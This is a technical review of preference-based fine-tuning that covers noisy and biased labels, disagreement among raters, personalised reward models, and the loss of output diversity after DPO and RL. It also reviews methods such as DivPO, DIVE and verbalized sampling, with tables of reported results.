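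Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, gives every pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. At 1 the pair is treated as in ordinary DPO, at ½ it has no influence, and at 0 its label is treated as reversed. Pairs keep a weight of 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts their labels. They compared these methods on UltraFeedback with some labels randomly reversed. The table shows win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by another reward model.

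| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The added errors hardly hurt PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, though neither method found most of them. RW-DPO reduced the weight of about 30% of the reversed pairs and 12% of the others. If 20 of 100 pairs were reversed, it would down-weight about 6 reversed pairs and 10 others. At the end of training, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO on data without added errors. They may have corrected errors already in UltraFeedback, or kept the policy from fitting individual pairs too closely over two passes through the data.

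Cho and colleagues tested several losses on UltraFeedback without adding label errors. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 63% against DPO over seven test sets, and ROPO, which can discard pairs but not reverse them, had 59%. cDPO and RE-PO were both below 50%. RE-PO estimates whether each pair's label is reversed, so judging pairs individually does not guarantee an improvement over DPO.

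Yeh and Li found that on real data, rDPO gave a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. Removing pairs by majority vote improved rDPO each time, so cleaning still helped even with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels.

None of these losses solves the problem of biased labels. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, rDPO left the angle unchanged at 34° when errors depended on an irrelevant feature, and RW-DPO reduced it only to 32°, compared with 9° for correct labels. A policy that has learned the judge's bias will have large margins on the pairs the judge got wrong, so methods that rely on those margins will treat the wrong labels as reliable.

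### What one label can reveal

Even a method that knew people's true preferences could not find every random error. If 73% of people prefer A, a label for B may be an accident or the honest choice of someone in the other 27%. Luo and colleagues show that, if reversed and correct labels are equally common, the best possible test misclassifies a label with probability

1/(1 + exp(|d|)),

where d is the true reward difference. This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. To identify every error among 20,000 pairs, the differences would have to be about log 20,000 = 10, which corresponds to a preference of more than 99.99%.

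A developer can learn more about a dataset from a small set of carefully checked labels than from another automatic filter. For example, experts could check 200 pairs in which the chosen response is longer and 200 in which it is shorter. Error rates of 20% in both groups would give no sign of a length bias. If the error rates were 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, the difference would be about five standard errors, too large to be likely by chance. The developer would then need labels from a judge that does not share the bias toward longer responses.

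## What happens when people disagree about which response is better?

Many pairs of responses have no single correct label, although calculations of label noise assume that every pair has one. One person who asks how to poach an egg may want three short steps, while another may also want to know why the water needs vinegar.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how common such differences are, using the individual labels from two human-labelled datasets whose makers had published only combined verdicts. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs in which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs and sorted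 them by cause, allowing several causes per pair.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How to word a refusal | 20% | 0% |

The researchers inferred these causes without asking the raters. Still, most of the disagreements were about what people like or what the prompt meant, and careful checking would not have settled them.

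### One score for two groups

Suppose 60% of people prefer brief answers and 40% prefer long ones, and everyone chooses the length they like 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies these reward differences between a brief and a long answer that are otherwise equally good:

| Labels from | Brief answer wins | Reward lead of the brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who like brief answers | 90% | 2.20 |
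| People who like long answers | 10% | −2.20 |
| Everyone, pooled | 58% | 0.32 |

The pooled labels imply a slight preference for brevity that nobody in either group holds. If the two groups were the same size, their preferences would cancel out completely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates this with one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones.

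The pooled labels would also look the same if everyone preferred brief answers and random errors had reversed 40% of the labels. Recording who gave each label makes it possible to distinguish these explanations, because if preferences really differ, some raters will consistently choose long answers. Without that record, a developer might treat the minority's labels as noise. A filter that removed every label favouring the long answer would discard 42 labels in 100, 36 of which would reflect real preferences for long answers.

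A slight preference in the reward model can become a strong one in the policy. If the reference model writes brief and long answers equally often, the best policy with beta at 1 writes brief ones 58% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the share rises to 96%, and people who want long answers almost never get them. About 59% of users then get the length they like, compared with 52% when beta is 1, because that policy gives each length to users at random. To do much better, the model has to know which length each user wants.

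*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses as the Borda count discussed earlier would, ignoring how much each person has at stake. In the paper's invented example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the poorer ones.

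The voting rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater whose favourite response has one strong rival can lower the rival's score by marking it worse than responses they know to be bad.

Reward models are almost as decisive about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. *Diverging Preferences* reports on a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. On MultiPref, a judge model named a winner in 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

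Disagreement can make benchmarks unfair to some models. The researchers examined the 50 prompts in WildBench that seemed most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to answer or refuse, and in all 21 the benchmark's judge favoured the model that answered. A model whose developer had deliberately chosen the more cautious policy would lose points on each of these prompts.

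### Who are the raters?

Pooled labels favour the majority of raters, so what a model learns from them depends on who the raters are. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data came from 115 people, 28 of whom gave most of the labels. The data do not show who gave each label.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to do better in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer. Each score is linked to the participant's survey answers. The participants were still disproportionately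 White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

The ranking of the models changed with the raters. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a great deal. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 US participants choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice suited the population as a whole slightly better than the choice of a representative 100, but it suited non-white participants less well.

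Even the most popular model among the US participants was a person's top choice only 45% of the time. If people had chosen at random among four answers, it would have been the top choice about 25% of the time.

### Candidates that differ

Recruiting varied raters does not help if the candidate responses don't differ in the way people disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, the labels cannot reveal this difference.

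To compare people with models, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four responses. Two leaned in opposite directions on a question of values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. For most prompts, the two opposing responses contrasted either traditional with secular values or security with self-expression. People differed widely within each country, but the differences between countries were small.

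The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular values and self-expression, but only 41% of people's scores fell in that region.

That figure probably overstates the mismatch. It excludes every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Each person's score is also based on only a few choices, so part of the variation between people is chance. But when the researchers included the default answers, a substantial minority in every country still leaned towards security, and people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular values.

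Preference data built from these similar responses contain few comparisons between different values. When models wrote four responses to a prompt independently, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time on average. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional response, about 4% of single responses would lean traditional. About 8% of pairs would then contain one response that did and one that did not, so fewer than 800 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 could show which raters prefer traditional answers. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help, since more random wording need not express different values.

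Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead had one model write all four candidate responses in a single reply, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values". The model can then make each response differ from the ones before it. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a response emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%.

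To test the effect on learning, they used prompts from PRISM. For each of the four values, GPT-4o marked the candidate response that best expressed it, and the researchers trained models on these labels. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that Llama 3.1 8B expressed the value more strongly after SFT and DPO than before. A result of 50% means no change.

| Value that the labels favour | One model, independent candidates | 21 models, independent candidates | One model, contrasting candidates |
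|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Security | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Contrasting candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons across four training methods and two model sizes. A large pool of generators can help cancel out stylistic habits, but here it added little variety in values. The 21 models' answers came from PRISM, which limited them to about 50 words, perhaps leaving less room for values to show. The same judge supplied the labels and graded the results, which is a fair way to test whether a model can learn a given preference but does not show whether the answers stayed good in other ways.

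The team used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidate responses, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Finding representative raters was difficult even with paid recruitment. People over 55 struggled with the software, 69% of the Indian raters were men, and all raters needed some English.

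### When the prompt states the preference

When a user asks for a brief answer, there is no need to guess what length they prefer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models use such information. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four acceptable responses in different styles, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. In a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model should give the highest score to the response that fits the prompt.

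The best of 24 reward models scored the fitting response above a rival in 70.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. No model ranked the fitting response first among all four more than 49.3% of the time. If each comparison had an independent 70% chance of being right, a model would rank the fitting response first only 34% of the time, so the errors must cluster in certain tasks. The implied rewards of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO were higher for the fitting response in 55.4% of pairs, little better than chance.

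Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changed how models ranked the responses. Skywork-Reward-V2, the most accurate model on pairs, kept all four responses in the same order across three wordings 58% of the time. A much larger Qwen3 model, which was nearly as accurate, did so only 16% of the time.

These prompts and responses are all synthetic and differ only in style, so the scores may not carry over to real users. The task is also easier in one way than handling rater disagreement, because the prompt includes the preference. A reward model that often fails at this task is unlikely to infer preferences that the prompt leaves out.

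### A reward model for each group or person

Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups of raters. The preliminary study *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that these models matched each group's preferences better but required more computation.

The main objection is that this leaves fewer labels for estimating each group's or person's preferences. In the example with brief and long answers, the groups differ so much that a few dozen labels from each would be enough to detect the difference. If one group chose brief answers 60% of the time and the other 55%, each would need to provide about 800 labels for the difference to be twice its standard error. Individuals provide far fewer. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons and the median Community Alignment rater made 67, enough to estimate a single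 preference rate with standard errors of about 11 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

Most personal reward models therefore share nearly everything they learn. A common form is

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of features learned from everybody's labels, and w_u is a short list of weights for user u. Only the weights have to come from that user's own labels.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that models of this form learn efficiently only if users' weights vary enough to distinguish every combination of features that could change the best response. For example, if all raters cared about brevity and formality in the same proportion, their labels could not separate the two, and the model would have trouble serving someone who wanted brief but informal answers. The proof assumes that each user has one clearly best response to every prompt. Under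 that assumption, differences between raters help a personal model learn, although they make a shared model less accurate for each person.

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to make up for the shortage of labels with unlabelled responses. They train a reward model on each user's few comparisons, use it to predict which other responses the user would like or dislike, and train again with the confident predictions included. The method also pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, which makes scores for different prompts easier to compare. The table shows how often several methods correctly predicted the choices of users absent from the original training data.

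| Reward model | Simulated users | Reddit summaries, real users | Chatbot Arena, real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 89.0% | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe (shared features, personal weights) | 94.0% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| MRM (shared starting point, adapted to each user) | 92.0% | 69.8% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 95.5% | 70.1% | 81.0% |

Three personal methods, LoRe, PerSPL and MRM (from *One Adapts to Any*, 2026), all beat the shared model on Reddit summaries. In Chatbot Arena, where each new user supplied only 12 labels, LoRe and MRM did about as well as the shared model. PerSPL led by 2.9 points, not much more than the variation between training runs. Kang also describes the evidence for personal models as mixed, since some studies find that shared models match or beat them.

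### Learning a range of scores

Another option is to keep one reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each response. The model in *Diverging Preferences* does this by predicting a mean and a spread. A pair is likely to divide people if the means are close together and the spreads are wide. On MultiPref, this model predicted raters' choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% compared with 66.3%). When given one pair that raters strongly disagreed about and one they agreed on, it identified the disputed pair 62% of the time. The ordinary model did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

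Measuring disagreement directly also takes several labels per pair, so 10,000 labels cover only 2,500 pairs with four raters each. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the extra labels by using similar pairs to learn how much raters' judgments vary. They trained their model on the Anthropic data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it was uncertain where the two goals conflicted. Penalising that uncertainty made the model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On MultiPref, however, a model trained with their loss predicted only 53% of raters' choices.

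A range of scores can show a developer that people disagree, but not which user wants which response. Reproducing the population's variety does not solve this either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT on survey answers brings the variety of a model's answers close to that of the people surveyed. But if 60% of users prefer brief answers and the rest prefer long ones, a model that wrote brief answers for a random 60% of users and long ones for the rest would give only 52% of them the length they prefer.

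## Does preference data make a model's answers more alike, and can that be prevented?

Even when people agree about which responses are good, a prompt may have many good responses. A model that gives nearly everyone the same one is of little use for brainstorming or fiction. Researchers call this concentration on a few typical answers mode collapse. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid.

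### Which stage narrows the answers?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their main measure of variety was the average distance between these embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model at 100%.

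| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety in SFT, which trained them on reasoning written by only two teacher models. The Instruct models' SFT data came from more sources, and DPO caused much more of their narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on the Think model because little variety was left to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining variety from the Think model (11%) than from the Instruct model (about 37%). The two models' preference data also differed, and the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so it partly restored variety that earlier training had removed. The comparison shows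 that DPO can make a model's answers considerably less varied, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data.

Other model families show a similar decline. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diversity score for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model fell from 22.5% before SFT to 5.3% after DPO. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark study in which SFT and preference training each reduced variety. However, Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which RLHF made summaries more alike but had no meaningful effect on the variety of answers in general instruction following.

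Whether a model's answers appear more alike also depends on the measure. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model had learned to tell much the same story in different words, which a count of distinct phrases would have shown as an improvement.

### When is less variety an improvement?

A model's answers become more alike when it makes fewer kinds of mistakes, and that lost variety isn't worth recovering. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On IFEval, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming benchmark and less than 10% for another.

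Less variety among correct answers is still a disadvantage when a developer samples a model many times and takes the most common answer, because this voting works best when the attempts fail in different ways. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 attempts raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

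The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in fiction. A judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

### SFT can err in either direction

Skobelev and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuning always makes a model's answers less varied. They measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. If 70% of people answer yes to a survey question and 30% answer no, two random people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that answers yes 90% of the time is too uniform, because two of its answers match 82% of the time, and one that answers yes half the time is too varied, because they match only 50% of the time.

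Researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Before this training, three of the models repeated their own survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as different people gave the same answer. On programming problems, a similar ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' answers were more varied than those of human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers brought the models closer to the human level of variety, whether they had started above or below it.

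They also prove that the difference between the two rates of agreement is at most

√KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the distribution of people's answers and q is the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the rates can differ by no more than 10 percentage points. SFT reduces this divergence, so with enough data and a capable enough model, the variety should come out right.

The guarantee applies only to the population that wrote the data. A model that closely imitates two teachers will have only as much variety as those two teachers, which fits the large drop in variety in the Olmo 3 Think models. The guarantee also doesn't apply to preference training, whose target is the reference model reweighted by reward rather than the distribution of people's answers. More preference data bring the model closer to that target, even if the target is narrow.

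### Why familiar answers gain

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues argue that this creates typicality bias in preference data: raters favour the more conventional of two responses even when both are equally good. As a measure of how conventional a response is, they use its log-probability under the model before preference training. The learned reward is then

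r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x),

where r_true is the response's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. The best policy under the RLHF objective is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Since exp((α/β) · log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α/β), substituting this reward gives

π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

Without the bias, the power is 1, and equally good answers keep their original proportions. If α is 0.2 and beta is 0.1, the power is 3. Here is the effect on three equally good answers:

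| Answer | Probability before | Cubed | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| B | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| C | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

Answer C would need a reward 0.2 × log(50/20) = 0.18 points higher than A's just to keep its original odds against A.

Collecting more labels from the same raters does not help, because their shared taste for the familiar does not average out as random errors do. It only makes the estimate of α more precise. Raising beta to 1 would lower the power to 1.2, but it would also limit the improvements in real merit that the training is meant to produce.

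### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the response more probable under a base model got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from a base version of Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in probability to one above it raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

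That is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or organisation, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

A bigger problem is that the estimate and the formula use different units. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the power should be

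1 + α/(nβ).

With α at 0.57 and beta at 0.1, the power is 6.7 for a one-token answer, 1.2 for a 30-token joke and 1.03 for a 200-token response. This bias could make a model choose the same name or number almost every time, but on its own it would hardly narrow the range of longer answers. A smaller beta strengthens the effect, but even at 0.01 the power for 200 tokens is only about 1.3.

Replacing people with judge models may not remove the bias either. In four preference datasets, including the GPT-4-labeled UltraFeedback, base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. These pairs were not matched for quality, so better writing may explain part of the agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for a related bias, in which a reward model's scores depend on how much more probable a response is under some language models than under others. It suggests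 that reward models trained on data full of Llama, Qwen and Gemma responses may reward those models' styles.

### Narrowing without biased labels

The experiment with invented people shows that training can make a model's answers more alike even if the labels are not biased towards familiar answers. Lanchantin and colleagues asked for a first name, a city and an occupation in a strict format, and a program checked only the format. In the DPO runs, the chosen response had the right format and the rejected one did not, so the labels did not depend on which name the model gave.

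When the model kept generating new pairs during training, the number of distinct names, cities and occupations averaged 8.5% of the number of valid outputs, down from 24.1% before training. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because the original model got the format right only 46% of the time, and repeats become more common as valid outputs increase. But the number of distinct first names also fell, from about 1,390 to 1,160, even though the number of valid outputs more than doubled. When the model trained on a fixed set of pairs instead, the number of distinct first names rose to about 2,280. The loss of variety therefore seems to come from feeding the model's own output back into training, at least in this task with a single prompt.

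Ordinary reinforcement learning gives common answers a similar advantage. If a policy chooses among a few answers, each update changes an answer's logit in proportion to

p · (r − r̄),

where p is the answer's probability, r its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Suppose two good answers, each worth 1, have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a bad answer worth 0 has the remaining 20%. The average reward is 0.8. The update raises the commoner good answer by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the rarer one by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens although they are equally good.

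*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to this objective and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by that answer's probability. In the example, the more common good answer would then get no push, the rarer good one a push of 0.4 and the bad one a push of −0.4. With this change, training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

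Changing the KL penalty alone is unlikely to keep a model's answers varied. Skobelev and colleagues summarise theoretical work in which common rewards led to policies concentrated on few answers under two forms of the penalty. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety without a KL penalty, but they solved only 50–61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the Think model. They may have stayed varied partly because training changed them less.

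In extreme cases, preference training can collapse a model's vocabulary, making a single token more probable than the ones the base model would have predicted. *ECHO* (2026) traces this to a shift in the model's internal state that is the same for chosen and rejected responses, so the ranking loss barely penalises it. Penalising the shift prevented collapse even with three times the original training budget. Accuracy at ranking new pairs, a standard check, can miss the problem. Across training runs, it correlated negatively (−0.78) with an external judge's verdict.

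Nobody has shown how much of the overall narrowing comes from the labels and how much from the training objective. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality bias in existing labels but did not compare otherwise identical models trained on labels with and without it. Their estimate suggests that the bias matters most for short answers, but the example of the invented people shows that even short answers can narrow without it.

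### Choosing a rare response over a common one

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, replaces the usual pairing of the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, then trains with the ordinary DPO loss:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt from the model and score them with a reward model.
2. Put every response whose score lies within ρ percent of the top of the score range into a high group, and every response within ρ percent of the bottom into a low group.
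3. Use the rarest response in the high group as the chosen one and the commonest in the low group as the rejected one.

Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, unusual words, or a judge model's rating. The table shows the method applied, with ρ at 30%, to invented ideas for a story about a lighthouse. Scores run from 0 to 10, so the high group starts at 7 and the low group ends at 3.

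| Idea | Score | Probability | Usual choice | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper finds a message in a bottle | 10 | 40% | Chosen | |
| The lamp draws a swarm of rare moths | 8 | 4% | | Chosen |
| The keeper's cat goes missing | 5 | 15% | | |
| The keeper wakes, and it was all a dream | 2 | 30% | | Rejected |
| A list of lighthouse facts with no plot | 0 | 11% | Rejected | |

The usual preference pair would make the most common idea even more common. DivPO instead trains the model to prefer a good idea it seldom gives over a poor one it gives often. This roughly amounts to making α negative in the formula for typicality bias. If α were −β/2, each answer's probability would be raised to the power 0.5 and rescaled, so the three equally good answers at 50%, 30% and 20% would move to 42%, 32% and 26%.

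For the invented people, every output in the right format counted as equally good, so answers could vary with almost no loss of quality. When both methods generated new pairs during training, the average share of distinct names, cities and occupations was 54.1% with DivPO and 8.5% with DPO. The paper calls this 45.6% more diverse, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points, and the share was more than six times as high with DivPO. The average reward score was also slightly higher with DivPO, at 0.141 compared with 0.139.

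Stories involve a real trade-off. In one test, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, and its reward score was 6.4% lower. An untrained copy of Llama then wrote paragraph-long stories from each model's words:

| Source of the five words | Distinct words in the stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 766 | 0.1609 |
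| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

With 30% of responses in each group, DivPO's stories contained 15% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 2.3% lower. At 50%, they contained 30% more distinct words and scored 6.7% lower, because every response then belongs to one of the two groups and a mediocre one can become the chosen response. The same reward model selected the training pairs and scored the results, so human readers could see a larger or smaller drop in quality. The reward model may also have overrated a rare response with a high score, so DivPO needs a reliable reward model more than ordinary selection does.

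### Keeping solutions varied over several rounds

Narrowing can build up when a model trains repeatedly on its own responses. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, tried to prevent this in mathematics, where a program can sort solutions by whether the final answer is correct. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. Sample 10 or 50 solutions to each problem and add them to those from earlier rounds.
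2. Separate the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.
3. Remove outliers, meaning solutions whose embeddings lie far from the rest.
4. Pick one solution at random, then repeatedly add whichever one makes the selected set most varied, until there are up to five of each kind.
5. Pair the correct solutions with the incorrect ones and train on the pairs.

If nine correct solutions use algebra and one uses a table, step 4 will probably select the table solution early, whereas random selection would leave it out half the time. Step 3 is included because the most unusual solution is often unusual for a bad reason, and accuracy fell when the researchers selected for variety alone.

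They trained Mistral 7B for up to six rounds and reported the best round for each method. These are the results with 50 solutions per problem, where higher variety scores mean more varied correct solutions:

| Measure | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
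| Solved in one attempt | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Solved at least once in 50 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

Variety rose by 13% to 45%, and single-attempt accuracy did not fall. Varied solutions should mainly help a model that gets many attempts, but the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts did not rise, and on MATH it fell by two points. The extra variety may be more in how the solutions are written than in the ideas behind them.

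Sampling more solutions does not by itself increase variety. On GSM8K, raising the number of samples from 10 to 50 lowered the variety of wording from 0.345 to 0.309 with ordinary selection, but raised it from 0.397 to 0.448 with DIVE.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to whatever it is asked. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is the best-known joke, but a typical set of five contains different jokes. They measured the variety of 30 responses per prompt, averaged over several models:

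| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for a plain list of answers produces 59% to 89% of the gain from asking for five answers with probabilities, so the probabilities matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from requesting probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt, which asks for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The instructions also appeared in different places in the two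 requests, which may explain part of the difference.

Here too, more varied answers scored lower on quality. Asking a model for five answers with their probabilities lowered a judge's quality score by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones. Letting the model reason first removed nearly all of the loss for smaller models and slightly improved the larger models' scores.

Verbalized sampling, which changes the request given to the model, raised the diversity score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after DPO from 5.3% to about 15%, two thirds of the base model's level. This suggests that the model could still produce much of the base model's variety after preference training, but that the usual request did not elicit it. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off the Think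 models' reasoning, which restored almost no variety.

Song places verbalized sampling at the step where developers generate candidate responses. The Community Alignment dataset used a similar method, in which one model wrote contrasting candidates in a single reply. Verbalized sampling can also supply rejected responses. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, its solutions were wrong 34% of the time with a direct request and 74% with verbalized sampling. But more varied candidates do not change how people judge them. If raters still pick the most familiar of five jokes, that joke becomes the chosen response, so a developer would also need a selection rule such as DivPO's.

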